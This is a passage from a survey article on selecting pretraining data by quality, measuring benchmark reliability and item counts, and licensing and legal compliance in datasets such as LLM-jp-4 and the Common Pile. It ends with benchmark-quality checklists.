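4. The team selected 30 billion tokens in several ways. For a single criterion, they took the highest-rated documents but preserved the mix of sources and fields. For the overall score, they drew at random from documents with the same rating.
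5. They trained a new model with 1.3 billion parameters on each selection and tested it on ten benchmarks, including MMLU.

The small model was necessary because GPT-4 cost about 39 cents per document, which would have come to roughly $170 million for the whole corpus. DataMan gave the same overall score as GPT-4 on 81% of test documents. The check of GPT-4 against human raters was much weaker. They agreed more than 95% of the time, but the check used only 20 documents, half of them clearly good and half clearly bad, while most web pages fall somewhere in between.

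| Training text | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 billion | 44.9% |
| Random | 45 billion | 46.8% |
| Lowest perplexity | 30 billion | 41.7% |
| Highest perplexity | 30 billion | 43.5% |
| High educational value, by an earlier method | 30 billion | 46.7% |
| DataMan overall score of 1 | 30 billion | 38.4% |
| DataMan overall score of 3 | 30 billion | 44.6% |
| DataMan overall score of 5 | 30 billion | 49.1% |

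A model trained on the top-rated text scored 2.3 points higher than one trained on 50% more randomly chosen text. Scores rose with each step up in rating, which is better evidence than any single comparison because five models would fall in that order by chance only once in 120 times. Differences between individual criteria are less convincing. Selecting for consistent style gave 48.7% and selecting for accuracy gave 47.7%, but a one-point gap between two training runs could easily be chance.

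Both perplexity filters did worse than random selection, and the one that kept the most predictable text did worst. Low perplexity indicated good text in CCNet only because its model was trained on Wikipedia. Peng and colleagues used a general-purpose model, which probably also gives low perplexity to repetitive boilerplate.

The comparison at equal token counts leaves out the computing used to rate the corpus. By the usual rule of thumb, processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per model parameter, and training on it takes about six. By this estimate, rating the whole corpus took nearly six times as much computing as training one of the 1.3-billion-parameter models, and more than eleven times as much as training on the extra 15 billion random tokens. A developer who wanted a single small model would have done better to train it for longer. The ratings are worthwhile for a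 developer who reuses them for many models or for a much larger one.

High general quality also doesn't make text relevant to a particular task. Peng and colleagues further trained their best model on highly rated legal documents. Its score on MMLU's international law questions rose from 25.5% to 35.5%, but its score on professional law fell from 33.9% to 24.7%, the level of random guessing. They present this as an improvement, though the average across the three legal subjects they tested rose by less than one percentage point.

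### Why the best-scored text can make a worse model

Training only on the highest-rated text can produce a worse model than training on a random sample from a larger pool. In *Learning from the Best, Differently*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored a large web dataset on several measures of quality and trained models on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained on the 100 billion top-scored tokens did worse than all the models trained on random samples from larger pools of up to 900 billion tokens.

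The likely reason is that the top-scored documents resemble each other. When He and colleagues converted documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, the lists for the top-scored documents were closer together than those for documents from the larger pools. A program that rewards educational value may fill a training set with textbook-style explanations and leave the model with few examples of anything else.

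Scoring documents on more qualities helps less than one might expect, because the scores overlap. He et al. had a GPT model score documents from 0 to 5 on 11 dimensions, including coherence, depth of knowledge, practical value, difficulty and factual accuracy. For example, documents that scored high on depth of knowledge also tended to score high on richness of knowledge, so selecting for both picks mostly the same documents as selecting for either one.

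Their method, ODiS, separates the overlapping scores with principal component analysis, which replaces them with combinations that are uncorrelated with each other. Take just two scores, x for depth and y for completeness, that vary equally and tend to rise together. The new scores are

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2

The covariance of u and v is half the difference between the variances of x and y. That difference is zero here, so u and v are uncorrelated. A document with 5 for both depth and completeness scores highest on u, and one with 5 for depth and 0 for completeness scores highest on v. ODiS does the same with all 11 dimensions, keeps the four combinations that account for the most variation, and takes a quarter of the training text from the highest-scoring documents on each. The four selections overlapped by only about 2%.

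| Training text (100 billion tokens) | Average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Top of the first combination only | 57.1% |
| Top of the four combinations' average | 58.6% |
| Random | 63.2% |
| Random sample from the top 700 billion tokens, by the same average | 63.7% |
| ODiS | 66.0% |

In another experiment, He and colleagues got 65.6% with what appears to be the same four-part selection, so its lead over random text is probably larger than the noise between runs.

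ODiS treats a high score on each combination as a sign of quality, which is doubtful for all but the first. In the example above, a high v means a document is deep but incomplete. The mathematics would work equally well with y − x, which favours shallow but complete documents. ODiS probably succeeds because it collects several kinds of text, including some that are not the best.

This also helps explain DataMan's success. DataMan gave its top overall score to between a quarter and a third of the web pages in the corpus, so the winning model learned from a random sample of a large pool. Peng and colleagues' tests of the earlier rating method are consistent with this. On four criteria, taking only the top-scored text never did better than looser sampling, and on "required expertise" it did 2.1 points worse.

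Another limit on strict selection is how little data it leaves. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) point out in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that a developer who keeps a share k of a corpus of D tokens has only kD tokens left. Peng and colleagues could select strictly because they needed only 7% of their corpus. A developer who needs 400 billion tokens from the same corpus has to accept almost everything or repeat the good parts, and licences may reduce the supply further. Results from models with about a billion parameters therefore don't show how strict the developer of a very large model should be.

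### How benchmarks shape the training data

In all these experiments, "better" text means text that produces a model with higher benchmark scores, which follows Xie's definition of data quality. This makes the argument circular, so a fault in the benchmarks can influence which text developers choose.

Nait Saada and colleagues provide a clear example. They studied a common type of filter, a classifier that learns to distinguish a small reference set of good documents from ordinary web pages. It then gives every page in the corpus the score

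s = g / (g + w)

where g is how likely such a page is in the good set and w how likely it is on the ordinary web. The team tried several reference sets, one of which was ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions. Selecting web pages with that filter gave the best score on ARC-Easy. By the usual definition, then, the finest training text is whatever most resembles the exam.

A document's style can also help it pass the filters. Developers use classifiers to find educational text, and *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewording a document in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough to get it into the training set.

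Contamination makes the problem worse, because quality filters can concentrate leaked benchmark questions in the training data. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of French and English models, reports an experiment in which the researchers mixed benchmark questions into a large body of web text and ranked everything with several quality classifiers. The classifiers known to produce better models also tended to rank the benchmark questions higher. If a filter keeps the top 5% of documents and a leaked question is always among them, that question is 20 times as frequent in the filtered text as in the unfiltered text. Some of the improvement that developers attribute to good text may therefore come from leaked questions. The researchers' own classifier did not noticeably favour benchmark questions, so filters can avoid this effect.

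Wrong answer keys could have a similar effect. If a developer compares two collections of economics text by their effect on MMLU scores, a collection that repeats the answer key's mistake about imports and GDP will earn a point for it. A few wrong keys hardly matter for models as small as those above, because their MMLU scores are too close to chance. Poor relevance is probably the greater danger at that size, since a developer who selects text by MMLU scores has a reason to prefer text on American law to text on Kenyan law, whatever the model is for. None of these studies measured the size of these effects.

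*CritiQ* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of the circularity by starting from people's preferences. Experts compared about 30 pairs of documents in each of three fields: code, mathematics and logic. A language model then proposed criteria that might explain the experts' choices, dropped those that predicted the choices badly and reworded the mediocre ones. On new pairs, a vote among the resulting criteria agreed with the experts 87% of the time, compared with 79% for educational value alone. The test included only pairs on which three annotators had agreed, so it left out the harder cases.

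Guo and colleagues still used benchmarks to show that the selected text was useful. They further trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text, and its average score rose from 22.7% to 26.0% with selected documents but fell to 22.2% with random ones. In logic, random text lowered the score from 32.7% to 30.1%. More data can evidently be worse than none when the model has already learned from a lot of similar text.

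### Signal and noise

Developers who compare datasets by training small models on them assume that the best dataset for a small model will also be the best for a large one. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested which benchmarks make this assumption safe. They used models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different datasets. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether a benchmark ranked the small models in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models.

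They define two properties of a benchmark:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of a model's last few scores during training / their average

The signal is how widely different models' scores spread on the benchmark. The noise is how much a single model's score varies near the end of training. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, the scores of a 1-billion-parameter model spanned 1.7 points across its last 30 saved versions. A one-point advantage for one dataset over another could therefore depend on when training stopped.

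Suppose 25 small models score between 30% and 36%, with an average of 33%, and each model's final scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The signal is the range divided by the average (6/33, or 0.18), the noise is the standard deviation divided by the average (0.5/33, or 0.015), and their ratio is 12. Across the benchmarks, this ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in how often small models' scores led to the right choice of dataset. Neither signal nor noise predicted much alone, because even a benchmark with steady scores is no help if all the models score the same.

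The ratio also explains why part of a test can work better than the whole. For example, a test might have two equally long subjects, each with a noise of 1 point. In the first, the models' scores are spread over 10 points. The second is so hard that every small model is guessing, so the spread is zero. The first subject alone has a ratio of 10. Averaging the scores from both subjects cuts the spread to 5 points but reduces the noise only to about 0.7, so the ratio falls to about 7.

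Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by their ratios and added them one at a time, best first. With only 16 subjects, comparing small models identified the right dataset 2.6 points more often than with the full test. On AutoBencher, a benchmark written by a language model, using six subjects raised this rate by 5 points. The team highlighted good results from among many subset sizes, which probably overstates the gains a little.

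Faulty questions may be one cause of low ratios. MMLU-Redux found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 MMLU subjects, and half of those subjects were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Heineman and colleagues take this as evidence that a low ratio may indicate poor quality, but the evidence is weak. Chance alone would put about seven subjects on both lists, and would put ten or more there about 8% of the time. A high ratio doesn't prove that a test is good either, because a contaminated test could clearly separate models by how much of the answer key they had seen.

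Developers can also get more information from the same questions. Heineman and colleagues measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, this raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0, and the ranking of models with 150 million parameters matched that of the larger ones for 77% of pairs instead of 46%. The small models get almost every problem wrong, but they differ in how much probability they give the correct solution. The measure still relies on the answer key, so when the key is wrong, a model scores better by giving the wrong answer more probability.

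### How many items a test needs

For finished models, the number of items depends on the difference an evaluator wants to detect. If two models answer the same n questions, both score near p, and their results have a correlation of r, then detecting a true gap of d at the usual 95% level, with an 80% chance of success, takes about

n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p)(1 − r) / d²

| True gap between two models near 80% (r = 0.5) | Items needed |
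|---|---|
| 5 points | about 500 |
| 3 points | about 1,400 |
| 1 point | about 12,600 |

Few benchmarks have 12,600 items, so most one-point leads in announcements of new models mean little. These figures apply when the goal is to estimate performance on the wider population of similar questions. Predicting the result of an existing benchmark without running all of it requires fewer items, and a lot of recent research is about how few are enough.

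In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how far apart two models' scores must be for a small selection of questions to rank them in the same order as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time. With 10 random questions from MMLU, the models had to be 20 points apart. The best method of choosing questions reduced this to 3 points, but it used the results of 300 earlier models. With 250 questions, a 2-point gap was enough, and random selection did about as well as the more sophisticated methods.

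That is a lower standard than the one in the table, since guessing would get the order right half the time. Small selections also fail at comparing similar models, which is what people most need them for. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, too close for 25 questions to rank them reliably.

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the newest large study, covers 70 benchmarks. It measured how far, on average, the score on a random selection of items was from the score on the full benchmark. Agent benchmarks, which test models on tasks with many steps, needed a larger share of their items.

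| Share of items kept | Average error, text benchmarks | Average error, agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.4 points | 13.3 points |
| 10% | 3.2 points | 5.5 points |
| 20% | 2.1 points | 3.7 points |
| 50% | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |

Most random selections do better than these averages suggest, but a few do much worse. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so an unusually easy selection raises all their scores together. The standard deviation of this shared error is

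s = σ × √( (N − k) / (k(N − 1)) ) × √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/M )

where N is the number of items in the benchmark, k the number kept, σ the standard deviation of a model's results on single items, ρ the average correlation between models and M the number of models. Take 100 items from a benchmark of 1,000, with 50 models that score about 80% and a correlation of 0.3. The shared error has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so about one selection in 20 will be off by more than 4 points for the average model. Testing more models barely helps, because ρ stays the same.

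Their remedy, BestRand, draws many random selections of items, runs a few cheap models on a larger pool, and keeps the selection on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the pool. At 10% of the items, this cut the average error on text benchmarks from 3.2 to 2.7 points. Whether this improvement matters depends on how the scores are used. An error shared by all models hardly affects their ranking, provided that they all answer the same questions, but it matters a great deal to a company that applies stricter safeguards above a fixed score.

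Other methods predict the full score from a model's pattern of right and wrong answers. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) chooses questions that track the total score without duplicating each other, then fits a regression to the results of earlier models. ODiS similarly looks for text that adds something different. With 30 earlier models and 5% of the questions, the regression predicted scores better than the established methods, but it struggled when there were very few earlier models. A new benchmark has no earlier results to fit, and a new model may fail in ways that older ones did not.

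Some decisions require nearly all of a benchmark's tasks. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results to find the smallest share of tasks that would usually give the same verdict as the full benchmark on which of two systems is better. The rules allowed at most 5% wrong verdicts in either direction and 25% undecided comparisons, and the tasks had to cover every part of the benchmark in proportion. AppWorld, a test of agents that use apps, needed 15% of its tasks, while SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the original SWE-bench, did not meet the targets even at 95%.

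These figures partly reflect how strict the rules are. Huang counts a lead of a single task as a real difference, although on the 500 tasks of Verified such a lead is well within random error. Reproducing that lead takes nearly the whole benchmark and is of almost no use to a buyer. When Huang asked only whether one system was at least 5 points better, Lite needed fewer tasks. Relaxing the coverage rule by one task per group also lowered its requirement to 75%.

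Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks and conclude in *Are We Testing Too Much?* that no single share of items is safe for every benchmark. They also distinguish shrinking a benchmark from repairing it. A small subset that perfectly reproduces MMLU's scores also reproduces the effect of its wrong answer keys.

A smaller test, however, is much cheaper to check. Suppose an evaluator can either pay experts to verify 250 questions or use 5,000 unchecked ones, of which 6.5% are faulty. For a model with a true ability of 90%, the checked set gives a margin of error of about 3.7 points. The unchecked set gives a margin of only 1 point, but its score is 5 to 6 points too low. The checked set is therefore better for measuring how good the model is. The unchecked set is probably better for ranking two models a few points apart, as long as both models are equally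 likely to match the faulty answer keys.

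## Legal compliance in the LLM-jp-4 training data

Laws and licence terms also limit how much text a developer can use. LLM-jp, a Japanese research community with more than 2,600 participants, has published unusually detailed rules for staying within those limits. The National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo, which organises the community, released two models called LLM-jp-4 in April 2026. One has 8.6 billion parameters, and the other has 32 billion but uses only 3.8 billion for each token.

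*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for every dataset. Outsiders must be able to obtain it, or to build an equivalent from public information about its sources and processing. Both the way the dataset was made and the way LLM-jp uses it must also be legal. The second requirement matters because people often attach permissive licences to data they had no right to license.

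### Five release levels

LLM-jp gives each dataset a release level, which determines what the team may do with it.

| Level | Train internal models | Train public models | Show passages in search results | Redistribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| L2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| L3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| LX | Yes | No | No | No |
| LZ | No | No | No | No |

The public LLM-jp-4 models use only data from levels L1 to L3. LLM-jp can train these models on a news article at L3, for example, but a search tool connected to a model can't show users a passage from the article, and LLM-jp can't include it in a corpus for others to download.

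These distinctions probably come from Japanese copyright law, which allows copying for data analysis, including model training, unless the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright holder. The law gives much less freedom to republish the text.

Liu and colleagues say the team checks the licence, Japanese law, and the dataset's history, traced through papers, repositories and dataset makers' published descriptions, but they give no step-by-step rule for choosing a level. Agreements with data owners seem to matter too. NWJC, a web corpus that the National Institute for Japanese Language and Linguistics supplied under a joint research agreement, is at L2. Kawahara (河原, 2025), in *日本語に強い大規模言語モデルの開発のためのコーパス構築*, lists two planned additions from other institutions. About 300,000 government publications from the National Diet Library are for training only (L3), and three million page images of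 classical Japanese books, with their text, are for training and search (L2).

Every source in the pre-training corpus is at L1 except NWJC and a news collection at L3. According to the published sampling weights, those two supply about 9% of the Japanese text in the first phase of training and just over 1% of all the text.

Surprisingly, L1, the level that permits redistribution, includes trillions of tokens of ordinary web text from Common Crawl and 82 billion from Reddit. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Common Pile v0.1* that the open licence on a web corpus such as FineWeb covers only the collection, and that the individual pages' authors keep their copyright. LLM-jp-4 is therefore compliant in the sense that its makers believe the law permits each use, but most of the authors never agreed to it. Schweter and Genêt (2025), in *The German Commons*, consider it infeasible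 to get authors' consent at the scale of the web, and note that it's often hard to establish where a page's text came from.

### Text made with other companies' models

LLM-jp is much stricter about text that other companies' models generated or selected. It excludes any dataset whose makers used OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama, even if the dataset has a permissive licence. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models. The Llama licence sets rules for naming models trained on Llama's output and adds conditions for products with a very large number of users. LLM-jp wanted to release its models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which imposes no such conditions.

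The team therefore rebuilt two popular datasets. One is FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages whose makers trained their selection program on labels from a Llama model. Although Llama wrote none of the text, LLM-jp relabeled the same 450,000 pages with Qwen3-32B, an open model. It then trained a new selection program and ran it on 24.5 billion pages, which took about a day and a half on 128 processors.

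The other dataset was a mathematics corpus that Llama had partly rewritten. LLM-jp repeated the rewriting with gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released under an open licence, and got 67.4 billion tokens instead of 79.4 billion. Adding this corpus was the only one of five changes the team tried for the second phase of training that clearly raised scores. But the team didn't compare it with the Llama version, so nobody knows whether the substitution lowered performance.

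LLM-jp's careful check of dataset histories appears to have missed TinyGSM-MIND, a rewritten set of school mathematics problems in LLM-jp-4's later training data. Microsoft researchers generated the original problems with GPT-3.5 in 2023, so LLM-jp's own rule appears to exclude them.

Licence labels can also be wrong. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, gives the example of the Tamil Alpaca dataset. The dataset's page lists a licence that allows commercial use, but it derives from a Stanford dataset whose licence forbids it.

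### Training tokens and results

| Stage | Aim | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, phase 1 | Broad knowledge | 6.3 trillion |
| Pre-training, phase 2 | More mathematics and code | 4.2 trillion |
| Mid-training, phase 1 | Answering questions | 0.84 trillion |
| Mid-training, phase 2 | Handling long documents | 0.42 trillion |
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | Following instructions | 0.01 trillion |

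In a final step, each model learned from about 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers. LLM-jp had enough text even under its rules. It collected 19.5 trillion tokens for pre-training and discarded 8.9 trillion of them because the pages had little educational value.

The table below combines results from Liu and colleagues with those in NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs* (2026). The first two columns show averages over many tests, from 0 to 1. The last two show GPT-5.4's ratings of the models' conversations, from 1 to 10.

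| Model | Japanese tests | English tests | Japanese conversation | English conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 0.590 | 0.634 | 7.54 | 7.79 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B | 0.605 | 0.650 | 7.82 | 7.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.608 | 0.714 | 7.14 | 7.69 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.604 | 0.704 | 7.33 | 7.85 |

The best earlier LLM-jp model scored 0.307 on the Japanese tests, so this is a large improvement. NII emphasises in its announcement that the new models beat GPT-4o in conversation, but GPT-4o dates from 2024. On hard science questions in English, the larger LLM-jp-4 model scored 0.52, compared with 0.67 for gpt-oss-20b.

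LLM-jp-4's Japanese scores may be slightly inflated because the team trained it on the training portions of some of the test datasets. Its conversation ratings may also be inflated, because much of its fine-tuning data came from gpt-oss-120b, and a judge model from the same company might score that style higher.

None of these figures shows how much legal compliance reduced LLM-jp-4's performance. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about three times as many as LLM-jp-4, and this alone might explain its lead in English. Measuring the effect of compliance would require training the same model twice, once on compliant data and once on unrestricted data.

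### Using only openly licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind under a stricter rule. They accepted only text that is in the public domain or whose owner lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose, including commercial ones. Their dataset, the Common Pile, contains 7.6 terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. They excluded text written by language models and avoided sources prone to "license laundering", in which somebody republishes a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to give.

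To find open text on the web, the team used a program to search 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for pages that mention a Creative Commons licence. Because the licence may apply only to a photograph on the page, the team then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept those that put all their content under such a licence.

The strict rule leaves much less text. At roughly four characters per token, the Common Pile has just under two trillion tokens before cleaning, a tenth of what LLM-jp collected. To train a model on one trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues repeated some sources six times, and for two trillion they repeated some up to 16 times. Openly licensed text is even scarcer in other languages. For example, Schweter and Genêt's German collection has 154 billion tokens.

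Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets to measure the effect on performance. The Common Pile beat three other openly licensed datasets on every benchmark. FineWeb, a dataset of ordinary web text, did best on most benchmarks, though the Common Pile led on MMLU and on school science questions. The Common Pile did much worse on three tests of common sense, perhaps because it contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports.

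The team then trained two larger models with 7 billion parameters each. The one trained on a trillion tokens beat models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks. But those models date from 2023 and 2024, so better training methods may explain some of its lead. Qwen3-8B, which had a much larger training set, did better on most of the benchmarks.

At equal training budgets, models trained only on openly licensed text seem to do modestly worse, mainly on everyday knowledge. The limited supply of such text is probably a more serious problem, because a developer who can afford to train on tens of trillions of tokens can't find that much of it.

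In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) relaxed the rule and got better results. Their dataset of 211 billion tokens includes government web pages without an explicit licence and a lot of text generated by openly licensed models. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on it for 300 billion tokens beat one trained on the Common Pile, though models trained on two datasets of ordinary web text still did better. Much of the added text consists of instructions and worked problems, which could improve any dataset, so the result is weak evidence of how much licensing restrictions alone reduce performance.

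### Copyright law

European law also allows copying for text and data mining, but copyright holders can opt out in a machine-readable form. Common Crawl respects opt-outs in robots.txt, a file that tells web crawlers which pages to skip. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes a Dutch training set, points out that a valid opt-out can take other forms, so it isn't clear whether training on Common Crawl complies with the law. A site may also opt out after a crawler has copied it. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a Swiss model trained on 15 trillion tokens, applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to pages from older crawls.

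Developers also disagree about whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training text. If it does, a "share-alike" licence, which requires adaptations to carry the same licence, would apply to the model. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* excludes share-alike text for this reason, while the Common Pile includes it. LLM-jp trained LLM-jp-4 on Wikipedia, which has a share-alike licence, but released the model under Apache 2.0, evidently assuming that a model is not an adaptation. *Agaram 2.5B* takes the same view but describes the question as unsettled.

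American courts have not settled whether training on copyrighted work is "fair use", which needs no permission. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that two California judges ruled for AI companies in June 2025, though one warned that such copying will often be illegal. It also reports that Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's case summaries to train a competing search tool, but distinguished that tool from generative AI.

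### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data used in high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or grade exams. Training, validation and testing data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". Developers must also check the data for biases and gaps, and document where it came from and how people labelled and cleaned it. The data has to suit the setting, so a hiring program for Portugal needs data that reflects Portuguese applicants.

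Article 10 was due to apply from August 2026. The 2026 amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices.

Developers of general-purpose models have lighter data duties. Article 53 requires them to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. In the European Commission's template, they name large public datasets and list the top tenth of scraped web domains by amount of content. The summary is also required for open-source models. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The amendments didn't change either date.

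A large newspaper can use the summary to find out whether a developer scraped its site, but the owner of a small blog may not be able to. The summary also doesn't measure how accurate the training text is. A summary of LLM-jp-4's data in this form would be less informative than what LLM-jp has already published, which includes the size, release level and sampling weight of every pre-training source.

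### Licences and personal data in benchmarks

Anyone who downloads a benchmark copies its questions, and so needs permission or a legal exception. The benchmark's licence doesn't always provide that permission. MMLU's makers released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change it, but the questions came from other people's websites. Owners don't give up their copyright by making questions free to access, so MMLU's makers may have had no right to license them.

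*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) gives licence figures for a benchmark in which a model must judge from a medical article whether a treatment had an effect. The benchmark's questions and labels have the MIT licence, but only 170 of the 333 articles in the test set have permissive licences. Republishing only those articles would leave 613 of the 1,218 questions. At a score of 80%, the smaller test set raises the margin of error from about 2.2 points to 3.2, so complying with licences can make a score less reliable.

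Some benchmarks have no licence. By default, their authors keep their rights, and other people can't assume that they may copy the work. Desai and colleagues required a licence that covers research, so they excluded three candidates that lacked one from their study. One was SAFE, a collection of safety questions, and the other two tested for bias. The exclusions were not a judgment of quality, and the benchmarks' authors could fix the problem by adding a licence.

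A restrictive licence can also be useful to a benchmark's makers, as Scale AI hoped when it chose copyleft code for SWE-Bench Pro.

Benchmarks can also contain personal data. In the EU, an organisation needs a legal basis for using such data and should use no more than the purpose requires. Removing the name from a patient's record may not be enough, since a rare disease and an admission date can identify the person. Some tests require personal data. PersonalInfoLeak, one of the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues ran, checks whether a model reveals real people's email addresses, so its answer key has to contain those addresses.

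### Lawful data with other faults

The practitioners in the 2024 survey valued compliance largely because a licence gives permission to use a text, but a licence doesn't make the text correct. An openly licensed economics textbook could contain the same mistake about imports and GDP as MMLU's answer key, and a model would learn it just as easily as from an unlicensed one.

Legal caution can make a dataset less representative. American books take many decades to enter the public domain, so a collection of public-domain books leans towards old facts and attitudes. Patents are the second-largest source in the Common Pile, although their style is unlike most people's writing. Nguyen and colleagues removed Wikipedia articles about living people, films and sporting events, partly in case people objected to false statements about themselves. A model trained on the remaining articles will be less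 able to answer questions about these subjects, which many users ask about.

Developers can correct some of this imbalance with sampling weights. If LLM-jp had sampled all its pre-training text equally, 91.1% would have been English and 3.5% Japanese. It chose weights that raise the Japanese share to about 16%, and did not base them on the release levels.

There is some support for the view that legal compliance improves quality. Scientific papers and government records are often openly licensed, and they probably contain fewer mistakes than the average web page. This may be why models trained on the Common Pile did well on science questions. Establishing the origin of every dataset also helps a team judge how reliable its sources are. For example, when LLM-jp checks how a dataset was made to find out whose terms apply to the answers, it could also discover that an error-prone program wrote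 them.

Whether an inaccurate dataset is lawful also depends on which law applies. Copyright law has no rule against wrong answers, and the summary requirement for general-purpose models only covers disclosure. But Article 10 covers errors and representativeness, so from December 2027, a company that trains a hiring program on properly licensed but carelessly labelled CVs could be breaking the law because of the labels.

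## Checklists and automated audits of benchmarks

Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations for benchmark makers don't produce a rating of the finished benchmark. Other teams have turned similar advice into scored checklists and, more recently, into programs that inspect a benchmark task by task. Buyers who never read the test items could rely on these ratings if a good rating means the items are sound.

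### BetterBench and its points

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 criteria drawn from earlier papers and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. It groups them by stage of a benchmark's life, with 14 for design, 11 for implementation, 18 for documentation and 3 for maintenance. The fifth stage, retirement, has no criteria because nobody can judge it while a benchmark is still in use.

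At least two members of the team read each benchmark's paper, website and code and agreed on its scores. A benchmark earns 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning the matter without acting on it, and 0 for not addressing it. For example, one criterion is that the makers report how uncertain their results are. A benchmark whose paper mentions that scores vary between runs but gives no figures would earn 5. The team treats an average of 10 as reasonably good.

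BetterBench scored 24 benchmarks. On average, they received 10.7 for design and 10.1 for documentation, but only 6.1 for implementation. Only three came with an easy-to-run script that reproduced all of the original results, and 14 reported neither repeated runs nor an estimate of error. MMLU had the lowest weighted average, at 5.5, while GPQA had 11.0. The companies behind GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini had reported scores on both without mentioning that the two benchmarks differed in quality.

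All 46 criteria count equally, so comments in the code count as much as expert involvement. A developer could raise a poor average score in an afternoon by adding a quick-start guide, a contact address and a licence. Reuel and colleagues accept that developers could game the scores, but argue that a benchmark that meets only the easy criteria is still better than one that meets none. Even if they are right, someone who compares two benchmarks by their scores could choose the one with worse questions.

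### HOW2BENCH and the gap between awareness and practice

*Position* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2026) introduces HOW2BENCH, a checklist for benchmarks that test models on computer code. Its 55 items cover design (4), construction (19), evaluation (12), analysis (10) and release (10), and each is rated from optional to highly important. The team also checked 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 for many of these practices. Two people labelled each paper, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.76 to 0.92.

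| Practice that the paper does not report | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Stating a licence | 19.3% |
| Any check of data quality | 46.0% |
| Repeating the evaluation | 66.6% |
| Removing duplicates | 67.1% |
| Dealing with contamination | 79.8% |
| Considering code coverage | over 80% |

Code coverage is the share of a program that its tests run. When coverage is low, a model's code can contain a bug that no test reaches, as with the weak tests in SWE-Bench Pro. The other figures are probably somewhat too high, because the labellers counted a practice as absent if the paper didn't mention it. Some benchmark makers must have removed duplicates without reporting it.

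Cao and colleagues conclude that practice lags behind awareness, mainly because nearly as many benchmarks ignored coverage in 2025 as in the previous ten years combined. But this mostly reflects how many benchmarks people now publish. The number of benchmarks with manual checks more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, from 84 to 193, while the number of open-source benchmarks rose by 57%. Cao and colleagues also report that a growing share of benchmarks attend to data quality, so a typical new benchmark may be better than an old one even though there are more bad ones.

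They also surveyed 49 researchers, all of whom agreed that a checklist would improve benchmarks. More than 80% rated 47 of the 55 items as important. The exceptions are more informative than these high ratings, because respondents could call every item important without having to choose among them, as in the 2024 survey of practitioners. More than 40% thought it unimportant to record the hardware and software used in an experiment. Another 16% did not know that noisy data needs cleaning, and half of this group had published a benchmark. For most items, the obstacle seems to be lack of time, since many researchers knew about the practice but skipped it.

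### Why documentation needs a rubric

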